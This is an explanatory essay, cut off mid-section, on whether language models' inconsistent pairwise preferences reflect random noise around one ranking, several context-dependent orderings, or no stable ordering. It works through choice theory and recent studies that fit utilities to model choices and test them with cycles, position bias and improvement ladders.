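# Whether inconsistent preferences in language models are noise or several context-dependent orderings

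## What an inconsistent preference is, and four ways to explain one

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now ask these models to answer opinion surveys in place of human respondents, help judge research papers, and settle moral dilemmas, all of which involve making choices. When researchers ask a model to choose between the items in many pairs from one list, most of its answers agree with a single ranking of the list, but some contradict it.

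*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) gives a small example of inconsistent preferences. The paper tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should kill. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it also chose, by a wide margin, to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking of the three people fits all three results.

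Researchers disagree about what such contradictions are. They may be random error around one ranking, the result of several rankings that apply in different contexts, or a sign that the model has no ranking at all.

In this research, "preference" usually means only a pattern in choices. Philosophers tend to mean more than that; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's subjective evaluation of one thing against another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not follow him, but the narrow definition suits language models, whose inner states are in dispute. Chawla and colleagues say only that models answer *as if* rankings generated the choices.

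### Orderings, utilities and cycles

A preference relation on a finite list of items records which item of a pair the chooser prefers, and A ≻ B means that the chooser prefers A to B. The relation is complete if it covers every pair, and transitive if A ≻ C whenever A ≻ B and B ≻ C. A relation with both properties is an ordering. Without ties, an ordering is a ranking from first to last, and five items have 120 possible rankings.

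Preferences can be incomplete for good reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Most experiments on language models force a choice anyway. Chawla and colleagues note that models facing hard ethical questions often refuse to choose, or state that they are picking at random. Some apparent inconsistency may therefore arise because a model forced to choose between options it has not ranked picks at random.

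A utility function gives each item a number such that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, 0 represent the same ranking. On a finite list, a utility function exists exactly when the relation is complete and transitive. A cycle such as A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A rules out a utility function because u(A) would have to be larger than itself.

Three items form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of strict choice. Six are orderings and two are cycles, so a chooser who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average. Any reported rate of cycles can be compared with this baseline.

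The classic objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She owns stamp A and will pay ten cents to trade for a stamp she prefers. She swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the stamp she started with, thirty cents poorer. Another problem probably matters more for models that serve as judges. If a judge with cyclic preferences picks a winner through a series of paired comparisons, the winner depends on which pair comes first.

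### Why one answer per question is not enough

A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and, in most uses, draws from them at random, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) point out in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that transitivity is a statement about fixed preferences and does not directly apply to a system whose answers vary.

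Psychologists met the same difficulty with people. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, replaced the single answer with a choice probability, P(A,B), the rate at which a chooser picks A over B when the question is repeated. A is then preferred to B when P(A,B) exceeds one half. Transitivity becomes weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½.

When this holds for every triple, a utility function exists that ranks the items by majority choice.

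Experiments estimate choice probabilities from a finite number of answers, so their results contain sampling noise. If a model's true probability of picking A over B is 60% and a researcher asks ten times, B will come out ahead in about one run in six. An experiment with hundreds of pairs and ten answers for each will contain many such reversals, and some will complete a cycle that the true probabilities do not have. Tversky advised asking about a few well-chosen options many times rather than many options a few times each.

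### How consistent orderings produce a cycle

More repeats do not remove every cycle, and a cycle that survives them need not come from an inconsistent source. The standard demonstration is about voters. Nicolas de Condorcet published it in 1785, and Ramon Llull had written about voting by pairs in the Middle Ages. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives, three equal groups of voters hold three different rankings. Replace the voters with the answers of one model that follows each ordering a third of the time:

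| Ordering in force | Share of answers | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 1/3 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 1/3 | A | C | C |

In the column totals, A beats B in two thirds of answers, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds. These totals form a cycle even though each row is consistent.

The cycle in this example depends on the weights of the orderings. If one ordering produces more than half of the answers, it decides every majority and there is no cycle. With only two orderings, a majority cycle cannot occur unless they are exactly tied. A model without cycles may therefore still be switching between orderings, so counting cycles is a poor way to detect switching.

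Any single ordering agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so if orderings are drawn with fixed weights, the probabilities of those three choices add up to at most 2. If a model made each choice nine times in ten, the probabilities would add up to 2.7, which no such mixture of orderings could produce.

### Four explanations

The usual assumption is that there is one ordering plus random error. Each item has a fixed score, random error shifts both scores at each choice, and the item with the higher total is chosen. The closer two items' scores are, the more often the choice between them reverses. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, and most current methods for ranking language models or training them on human feedback use a related one. On this account, the athlete, the executive and the old woman have similar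 scores, and the cycle appears only because there were too few answers. The wide margin on the last pair makes that harder to believe, though one triple picked out of thousands is weak evidence against it.

The model may instead have several orderings, each tied to a recognisable context. A context here is anything outside the two options that an experimenter can hold fixed, such as the wording, the language or a role that the prompt assigns. For example, a model might rank the people in the car's path by vulnerability when the prompt casts it as a doctor, and by obedience to the law when cast as a judge. An experimenter who pools the two sets of answers will find contradictions that neither set contains on its own.

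The orderings may also alternate with no visible trigger. The prompt stays identical, and the random draw that produces the answer also determines which ordering it follows. Chawla and colleagues defend this view under the name "parliament of thoughts". They argue that millions of authors with incompatible values wrote the training text, and many annotators with different standards then supplied the feedback. This makes several orderings plausible but is only weak evidence that they exist, since training could just as well blend those authors' values into one set of scores.

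Chawla and colleagues also list correlated errors as a separate source of cycles, where the random shifts in different items' scores move together. For present purposes this is the same explanation, because jointly drawing a score for every item and then ranking the items by score amounts to drawing an ordering.

The last possibility is that no stable ordering exists, because what the chooser compares depends on the pair of options. Tversky's example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that the test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than some threshold, the employer takes the one with the higher score, and otherwise the one with more experience. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the applicants are as follows.

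| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

The intelligence gap between x and y is only 1, so experience decides and x wins. The gap between y and z is also 1, so y wins on experience. The gap between x and z is 2, so intelligence decides and z wins. This fixed and fairly sensible rule produces a cycle without any randomness. In the car dilemma, a model might similarly compare occupations when choosing between two men, but ages when choosing between an old woman and an athlete.

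Tversky showed that many other rules have the same problem. Suppose a chooser compares options attribute by attribute and adds up the advantages. With three or more attributes, the choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. If the chooser neglects small differences, preferences among some options can form a cycle.

He also tried to produce such cycles in people. The options were five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 (gamble e). He showed the odds as a sector of a disc so that small differences were hard to see. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern, and had them choose between each pair 20 times over five weeks. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them by a statistically significant amount. One student chose a over b 75% of the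 time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

Early replications agreed with the finding, but according to Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, more recent research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to Tversky's statistics, which did not allow each participant to have a different true order. The student just described is hard to classify. The student's choice rates for the five links of the cycle add up to 4.10, while a mixture of orderings can reach at most 4, since any one ordering must contradict at least one link. With 20 answers per pair, an excess of 0.10 is well within sampling noise, so the student may have been switching between consistent orderings.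 When Song and colleagues gave Tversky's gambles to ten of Meta's Llama models, they found few violations of transitivity of any kind.

### Where the idea of several orderings comes from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea that one chooser may contain several back to Plato and Bishop Butler, who likened conflict within a person to conflict among citizens. Choice theorists speak of partial preferences. Someone choosing a building design, for example, has one ordering by cost, another by sustainability and another by looks, and has to combine them. Steedman and Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for combining them can meet four plausible-looking conditions and always produce an ordering. Other theorists let a chooser apply several rationales without merging them. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) does this by generalising Tversky's employer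 example.

A second source is the view that language models hold many personas. *The persona selection model*, a 2026 post from the AI company Anthropic, compares a language model to an actor or author who can play a vast repertoire of characters learned from the training text. If these characters have different preferences, changing the character changes the ordering. But the post's main claim is that the assistant users meet is one of these characters, refined by later training. That would be a reason to expect one fairly steady ordering in ordinary use, and others only when a prompt elicits a different character.

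Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, starts from learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decisions that past rewards have built up and particular contexts activate. For example, a friend's smile rewards whatever thought led to it, and that thought becomes more likely in similar company. The Alignment Forum's page on *Shard Theory* extends the definition to artificial networks. The podcast AXRP (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, contrasts a coherent maximiser of utility with a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". The theory gives some support to orderings tied to contexts, as is often claimed, but a shard is not an ordering, because nothing in the definition requires it to rank every item on a list. If the pair on offer itself activates the shard, the theory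 leads to Tversky's cycles instead.

### What each explanation predicts for a new question

Each explanation implies a different recipe for forecasting an answer that nobody has yet collected.

| Explanation | What a forecast for a new pair needs | Contradictions within one fixed context |
|---|---|---|
| One ordering plus random error | The two items' scores | Only among items with close scores, and fading with more repeats |
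| Orderings tied to contexts | The context, then the ordering that goes with it | None beyond random error |
| Orderings with no visible trigger | Every ordering and its weight | Persist through any number of repeats |
| No stable ordering | The attributes of both options, and the rule for comparing them | Persist, in places that the rule picks out |

The explanations in the two middle rows are hard to tell apart because an undiscovered trigger looks the same in the data as no trigger. Evidence for hidden orderings can therefore always become evidence for context if someone later finds the trigger.

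Hidden orderings lead to one distinctive prediction, provided that the model keeps the ordering it draws for a whole reply. Suppose a model that draws from Condorcet's three orderings answers all three questions at once. No single reply will contain a cycle, although the pooled replies will. The answers within a reply will also be correlated. If a reply puts A over B, the model cannot be following the ordering B, C, A, so the probability that it puts C over A drops from two thirds to one half. However, a model with one noisy ordering can also avoid cycles by reading its earlier answers in the same reply and keeping to them. Asking the questions in separate conversations prevents this, but the model then draws a new ordering for each answer, so the answers are no longer correlated.

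Tversky's rule makes the boldest predictions, because it needs no earlier answers about the item. If we add a sixth gamble, f, with a 12/24 chance of $3.75, the rule predicts that the chooser will take e over f, because their odds are similar and e pays more. It also predicts that the chooser will take f over a, because f's odds are clearly better. No set of scores, one per gamble, can produce both of these choices and the rest of the chain, because a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and so on down to f, yet f would have to score higher than a.

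## Fitting one utility function to a model's choices

If a model has one ordering plus random error, a researcher should be able to score every item and use the scores to predict the model's new choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this on 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* and concluded that larger models have coherent value systems. Researchers have reused the method in several later studies, though some of these researchers doubt the conclusion.

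### Collecting the answers

The team began with 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are about the model itself ("You receive a kayak"), and others are about the world, such as an asteroid impact or a 10% fall in global poverty. In each prompt, the team labeled two outcomes Option A and Option B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to reply with only "A" or "B". Researchers call this a forced choice because the instructions don't allow a tie.

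The order of the options can affect the answer, so the researchers show the model each pair ten times in each order and pool the 20 answers into one choice probability. Twenty answers give only a coarse estimate. If the model's true probability of choosing an item is 60%, that item fails to win a majority of the 20 answers about a quarter of the time. But Mazeika and colleagues report in the longer NeurIPS version of their paper that more repeats had little effect on the fitted utilities.

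Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about 20 times each. The team asked about 8,965 of them, or 7%, and chose the pairs as it went along:

1. Pair the outcomes at random so that each appears in two questions, collect the answers, and fit a first set of utilities.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, look for those whose fitted utilities are close (the lowest 10% of gaps) and whose outcomes have appeared in few questions so far (the lowest 20%).
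3. Ask about 500 of these, adding random pairs if too few qualify, and fit all the utilities again.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Pairs with similar utilities are more informative than pairs like $500,000 and $10, where the model's choice is easy to predict. For the same number of questions, choosing close pairs gave more accurate utilities than choosing pairs at random. The held-out pairs that test the fit, however, are a random sample from the whole list.

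### From counts to utilities

The Thurstonian model gives each outcome o a normally distributed utility with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). At each choice it draws a utility for both outcomes, independently, and picks the higher. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For example, Φ(0) is 0.50 and Φ(1) is 0.84. With a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, the model has 1,000 parameters.

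A small example with invented counts shows how the fit works. The outcomes are receiving a kayak, a pet parrot and a coffee mug, and a researcher has asked the model to choose between the outcomes in two of the three possible pairs.

| Pair | Wins when listed first | Wins when listed second | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak over parrot | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Parrot over mug | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 14/20 = 0.70 |

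Adding a constant to every mean changes no probability, so we can set the mug's mean to 0. The unit of the scale is also arbitrary, so if we assume for now that all the variances are equal, we can set each to ½, which makes the square root equal to 1. Then we invert the formula. Φ(0.52) is 0.70, so the parrot's mean is 0.52. Φ(0.84) is 0.80, so the kayak's mean is 0.84 higher, at 1.36. The model predicts that the kayak beats the mug, a pair nobody has asked about, with probability Φ(1.36) = 0.91, or in about 18 answers out of 20.

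Suppose the researcher now asks the model to choose between the kayak and the mug, and the kayak wins only 15 of 20 times. A model with equal variances cannot reproduce this, because under it the kayak must beat the mug at least as often as it beats the parrot. Sampling noise might explain the shortfall, but the full model can also fit it by giving the mug a large variance. With means of 0.7, 0.5 and 0 for the kayak, parrot and mug, and variances of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.98, the predicted probabilities are 0.84 (kayak over parrot), 0.69 (parrot over mug) and 0.76 (kayak over mug), all close to the observed proportions. Separate variances therefore allow violations of strong stochastic transitivity, and the full model is not a single-scale model in the strict sense. But it still predicts that the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so no variances can produce a majority cycle.

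With thousands of pairs, no set of parameters matches every count, so a program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. The researchers then measure accuracy on held-out pairs by checking whether the item predicted to win more than half the time actually did. A prediction of 0.91 for the kayak counts as correct whether the kayak won 11 of 20 answers or all 20.

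### What the 23 models showed

Mazeika and colleagues compared their measures with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Average confidence, which is how often a model gives its more frequent answer, rose with the exam score (a correlation of 0.87), as did held-out accuracy (0.76). The logarithm of the cycle rate fell (−0.79), and they report that cycles drop below 1% of random triples in the largest models. The 23 models come from a few families, so they are not 23 independent pieces of evidence, but all the measures suggest that models with higher scores make more consistent choices.

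The conference version adds a comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4o and a program that answers at random:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Held-out accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Logarithm of cycle probability | −1.61 | −0.484 |

Random answers reach 58.7% confidence rather than 50% because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly. The cycle figures are harder to reconcile with the paper's text. GPT-4o is one of the most capable models in the set, but its figure of −1.61 is about 2.5% on the base-10 log scale used in the paper's plot, which is not below 1%. The random program's figure converts to 33%, although coin tosses should produce cycles in only 25% of triples. The measure may therefore count something slightly different from majority cycles.

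A model that always answers "A" gets a pooled confidence of exactly 50%, which is lower than even the random program's. So some of the increase in confidence with capability could come from weaker order effects rather than steadier choices between outcomes.

Still, 92% is far above 50%, which rules out the idea that GPT-4o's answers are mostly random. The result has held up on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran 28 such fits in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* and got an average held-out accuracy of 94.4%. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when they reworded the question.

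### Reading utilities from inside the model

The team also looked for the utilities in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations with weights fitted to predict some quantity. The model read one outcome at a time, and the probe estimated a mean and a variance for its utility, fitted to account for the model's choices. The probe's predictions were close to chance for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, but nearly as accurate as the directly fitted utilities for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

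The probe reads each outcome alone, so its scores cannot depend on the other option. Its success is some evidence against the view that the pair on offer determines what the model compares, at least for most pairs. It is weaker evidence for a single ordering, because a probe that must give one score per outcome will find the best single score even if the model switches between several orderings. A working probe also does not establish that the model uses the same information when it chooses.

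Some of what the probe picks up may also be shallow. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes reach a correlation of about 0.6 with preferences at a network's second layer, after little processing. A probe can probably do that well from wording alone, since descriptions of disasters and descriptions of gifts use different words. The direction the probes read keeps changing until about layer 26 and then settles, so the later layers may hold something closer to an overall evaluation.

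### What a high accuracy leaves open

Two outcomes drawn at random from a ranking of 500 are 167 places apart on average, and most such pairs are easy to predict. About 16% of random pairs lie within 42 places of each other. A fitted ranking that was right half the time on those pairs and always right on the rest would have an accuracy of 92%, which is GPT-4o's score. For an accuracy of 94.4%, the ranking would be at chance only on pairs within about 6% of the list's length. These calculations show only what the scores allow, and the real errors may be distributed differently. Still, a single accuracy score for all pairs is weak evidence of how well the ranking predicts the close ones, where most contradictions should be.

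The errors among close pairs need not be random either. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into 20 tiers of 25 and always prefers the higher tier. Within each tier its choices are full of cycles, but it makes the same choices every time. No single ordering describes this model. Yet only 4.8% of pairs fall within a tier, and some ranking will always get at least half of those right, so the best ranking would be at least 97.6% accurate. The cycle rate would not reveal the problem either, because even if each tier had as many cycles as 25 items allow, fewer than one random triple in a thousand would contain one.

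Switching between orderings can be just as hard to see. If a language model follows one ordering in 70% of its answers and another in 30%, the more common ordering determines the majority choice for every pair, so one set of utilities could predict all the held-out majorities, apart from sampling noise. If the two orderings disagreed on a fifth of all pairs, average confidence would be 94%, which is higher than GPT-4o's. The Thurstonian model is also a mixture of orderings, because it draws a utility for every outcome and each set of draws gives an ordering. The variation looks like noise because the Thurstonian model assumes these draws are independent, and accuracy on majorities barely tests that assumption.

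A better test compares the predicted probabilities with the observed ones instead of reducing both to a winner. Another checks items ranked close together, where the model is most likely to fail. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a Thurstonian model with one fixed variance to choices among 500 concepts, then samples triples of neighbours from the fitted ranking. With a shorter list, researchers can test every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) collected choices for all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, enough to calculate accuracy separately for near and distant pairs. Chawla and colleagues drop the normal distribution and test whether any increasing function of the gap between two items' scores could have produced the choices. As a stand-in for each item's score, they use its average win rate against all the others, known as its Borda count.

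### When the answer is always "A"

Pooling the two orders has a large effect on these close pairs. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. Pooling turns this into a 50–50 split, which the Thurstonian model treats as indifference.

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues defend this treatment by arguing that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking the same letter, much as an undecided person might always tick the first box. GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They also show that pooling raises held-out accuracy across a wide range of models, which they call strong evidence for their reading.

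The evidence is weaker than that, because a bias towards one position would produce the same results. Suppose being listed first adds a fixed bonus to an option's utility. The bonus will decide the choice when the options are close in utility and make no difference when they are far apart, as in the car example. Pooling would improve accuracy in this case too, since the bonus helps each option equally often. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that position matters most when two candidate texts are similar in quality, but this also fits both readings.

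The two readings differ in what they imply about close pairs. Suppose two outcomes have means that differ by 0.5 on the scale of the kayak example, and being listed first adds 2. The model then chooses the better outcome 99% of the time when it is listed first (Φ(2.5)) and 7% when it is listed second (Φ(−1.5)). Pooling the two orders gives 53%, and 20 answers are too few to distinguish that from indifference. Without the position bonus, the figure would be 69%. So if position is a bias, pooling hides real preferences in close pairs, which are the pairs that could show whether a model's contradictions have any structure.

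Position can have a large effect on the estimated preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which language models chose between texts by people and texts by language models. Across 27 runs, position decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. When Llama 3.1 70B compared its own product descriptions with those written by people, it chose its own in 83% of the cases where both orders gave the same answer, but in only 63% of all answers. If the remaining cases were true ties, 63% is the fair summary. If position overrode real preferences, the right figure is higher, though probably below 83%, because preferences were likely clearer in the cases that content decided.

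Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rare in larger models, but that may depend on the task. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave each of four models 1,200 pairs of summaries, in both orders and with no option to declare a tie. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%.

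A researcher can estimate the position effect instead of averaging it away. *DIAL* (2026) uses a Bradley–Terry model in which the probability of choosing the first-listed item is a logistic function of the score gap plus a constant b. Each language model has its own b, which is positive if it favours the first position and negative if it favours the second. Showing even one pair in both orders is enough, in principle, to separate b from the scores. Setting b to zero then gives the choice probabilities without the position effect. This method preserves small score gaps that pooling would shrink, but it assumes that position has the same effect on every pair.

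The most direct check on the indifference reading is to offer indifference as an answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added the options "Equal Preference" and "Depends" to questions about values, and the 24 models tested chose one of them in 48% to 100% of cases when asked to state their preferences. This supports the claim that forced choices hide a good deal of indifference. However, "Depends" can also mean that the preference varies with circumstances, which is closer to having several orderings than to having none.

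An experiment on GPT-4o poses a bigger problem for the defence. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated from its fitted utilities that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives from different countries on a graded scale. It rated all nationalities equally when the scale had a neutral point, but produced a hierarchy of countries when the scale had none. If GPT-4o had expressed indifference only by favouring one answer position, pooling would have cancelled that habit and left the countries equal. Either GPT-4o's neutral answers hide a slight leaning, or forcing a choice creates leanings that pooling does not remove.

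## How much inconsistency remains, and whether it shrinks with scale

A fitted utility function can correctly predict the preference in 92% of new pairs and still be little use for pairs whose options have nearly equal utility. Several research groups have therefore used tests with fewer easy cases. Their results range from almost no inconsistency to failures in most of the tests, depending on the measure and the model, and differ on whether larger models are more consistent.

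### Ladders of improving outcomes

If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome. The resulting seven statements, ordered from worst to best, differ in one property, such as the quality of a generator.

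OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, and the researchers kept 100. For a ladder to be kept, GPT-5.5 had to rank all seven statements in the intended order and choose the better one in at least 95% of direct comparisons. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Its verdicts were inconclusive for 115 of the 146 ladders, but the researchers did not drop ladders for that reason.

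Each model chose between every ladder statement and 30 fixed statements from other categories, giving 20 answers per pair, ten in each order. One ladder and one fixed statement produce a curve of seven win rates, p₁ to p₇. The curve passes the test, which Ajayi and colleagues call strict monotonicity, if it never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

With 100 ladders and 30 fixed statements, each model has 3,000 curves. The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting a model as two if they ran it both with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). On average, 59.5% of curves passed, ranging from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 with only pre-training to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

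Yet most curves have a clear trend. When the researchers fitted the closest curve that moves in only one direction, it accounted for an average of 93.2% of the variation in win rates. One scale predicts most of the answers here too. The researchers fitted a logistic model with one slope for the ladder and one score for each fixed statement, which is close to a Bradley–Terry model. Given one held-out win for the ladder statement and one held-out loss, the model assigned the higher probability to the win 91.8% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the steps, the figure was 66.4%.

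Models chose the better statement in 97.3% of direct comparisons within a ladder, so confusion about which statement is better does not explain the failures. In a typical contradiction, a model picks step 5 over step 4 and step 4 over the fixed statement, but picks the fixed statement over step 5. These reversals are rarer than the 59.5% pass rate suggests. A curve passes only if all six of its steps hold, so if reversals were independent, about 8% of steps would go the wrong way.

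GPT-5.4 comes in three sizes, which allows a comparison within one family:

| GPT-5.4 model | Direct comparisons correct, reasoning off | Direct comparisons correct, reasoning on | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 95.8% | 98.5% | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 98.4% | 99.2% | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 99.0% | 99.4% | 41.3% | 58.6% |

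Reasoning raised the pass rate at every size, but the largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than Mini both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than the largest GPT-5.4 model did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge from scale.

### How often a single noisy utility would fail

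Strict monotonicity is a harsh test, because one answer out of place can fail a whole curve. To see how harsh, suppose that the Bradley–Terry model generates every answer and that the fixed statement is exactly as good as the middle step. Each step up the ladder adds a constant amount to the log-odds of choosing the ladder statement (the logarithm of its win probability divided by its loss probability). With 20 independent answers per step, the observed win rates would come out in order this often:

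| Added log-odds per step | True win rates from step 1 to step 7 | Curves that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18%, 27%, 38%, 50%, 62%, 73%, 82% | 23% |
| 1 | 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% | 58% |
| 2 | 0.2%, 2%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 98%, 99.8% | 86% |

So a chooser with one utility function and ordinary random error could easily score 59.5%. Random error can also make curves near the ceiling fail. A chooser that picks the ladder statement 99% of the time at all seven steps would pass only 31% of the time, because a single stray answer can break the tie.

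However, Ajayi and colleagues did not collect independent answers. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model draws its text, to zero. A model should then always give its most probable answer, so all ten repeats of a prompt should produce the same answer. The 20 trials therefore amount to two observations, one for each order of the options, and every win rate should be 0%, 50% or 100%. Under these conditions, a model with a single utility function cannot fail the test, even if it has a position bias. As the ladder statement improves, the model's answer in each order may switch from the fixed statement to the ladder statement, but never back.

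In practice some variation remains at temperature zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process many users' requests in batches, and that the details of the arithmetic for one request can depend on the others in its batch. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect is negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so it should flip answers only when a model is near a tie. A near-tie at one step doesn't change the order of the steps, because the win rate there still lies between those of its neighbours. At least two steps would have to be nearly tied with the same fixed statement for the order to change.

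Reasoning models vary more, since a small difference early in the reasoning can grow. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of translation and grammar, notes that some of them do not accept a temperature of zero. For these models, the 20 trials may contain a good deal of ordinary sampling noise.

Sampling noise therefore probably explains few of the failures when models answer without reasoning, and most of the same contradictions should reappear in a second run. This is evidence against a single ordering with sampling noise, but it doesn't show which alternative is right. If a model mixes three orderings, its most probable answers can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example. A model with one set of scores can also produce a cycle if it has small quirks in how it reads each particular pair and those quirks stay the same each time the question is repeated. Ajayi and colleagues define two checks for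 noise but include neither in their results tables. One simulates new counts from the observed win rates, and the other counts reversals too large to be chance.

The test also has the opposite fault of rewarding flat curves. A model that always answers "A" has a 50% win rate at every step and gets a perfect score. The researchers separately tested for a rising trend. Across the 16 configurations, the share of curves with a significant rising trend correlates negatively with the pass rate (about −0.54). Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest pass rate but the lowest share of significant trends, at 58%. Some of its lead may therefore come from fixed statements that it prefers to every step of the ladder or to no step.

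The lowest score, 10.1% for the pre-trained GLM-4.5, is doubtful for another reason. The researchers attribute it to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but their test for a rising trend was significant in 87.4% of the model's curves. A better explanation may be that they scored this model by its exact probabilities instead of counting answers. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip makes a curve fail. Without this model, the average pass rate is 62.8%.

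Ajayi and colleagues also argue that noise would cause failures evenly across subjects, whereas the failures they found cluster in contested ones. With reasoning on, 89% of curves passed for life and species, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. But noise would also produce uneven failures, because it causes more of them where the options are close. The samples are also small, with four ladders for life and species, three for personal freedom and one for religion.

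### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Revealed Preferences* that coherence rises with capability. They gave 20 models from ten providers pairs of tasks and told them to name the one they preferred and then do it, so the choice had a consequence, unlike a choice between hypothetical outcomes.

One set of tasks had 200 questions in ten categories. Quora supplied 180 of them, and the researchers generated the other 20 from essays that models had written on topics of their choice. They sorted the questions into 20 groups, each with one question from every category. Each model chose between the two questions in every pair within a group, which gave 900 choices and 2,400 triples per model. A second set had 180 professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark.

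On the Quora set, more capable models tended to have lower cycle rates. The logarithm of the cycle rate had a correlation of −0.67 with an index of general capability, and between −0.64 and −0.82 with six other capability measures. More capable models also tended to choose more decisively, as the average distance of their fitted win probabilities from 50% rose with capability (a correlation of 0.51).

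These two trends may be the same trend. Each model answered each question once, at a temperature of 1, so sampling noise alone can produce cycles. Suppose a model has one ordering and follows it with probability p in each of a triple's three pairs. The three answers then form a cycle with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% for p = 0.5, 9% for p = 0.9 and 3% for p = 0.97. A model that became more decisive would therefore show fewer cycles even if its underlying ordering stayed the same.

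Position bias contributes too. Wang and colleagues randomised which option came first but did not show each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would appear to choose at random. When they removed the models with a strong position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the Quora set, with 14 models left, and to −0.25 on GDPval, with 13 left. The GDPval figure is not distinguishable from zero. They prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a model that contradicts itself incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for deciding whether to rely on a model, but the cause matters for deciding whether the model has several orderings.

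The comparisons were also fairly easy. Each pair contained options from two different categories, and models had strong preferences between categories. The favourite category would typically beat the least favoured about 97% of the time. Like the random triples of Mazeika and colleagues, these triples rarely include the close choices that the ladders are meant to test.

### Two ways of asking for a price

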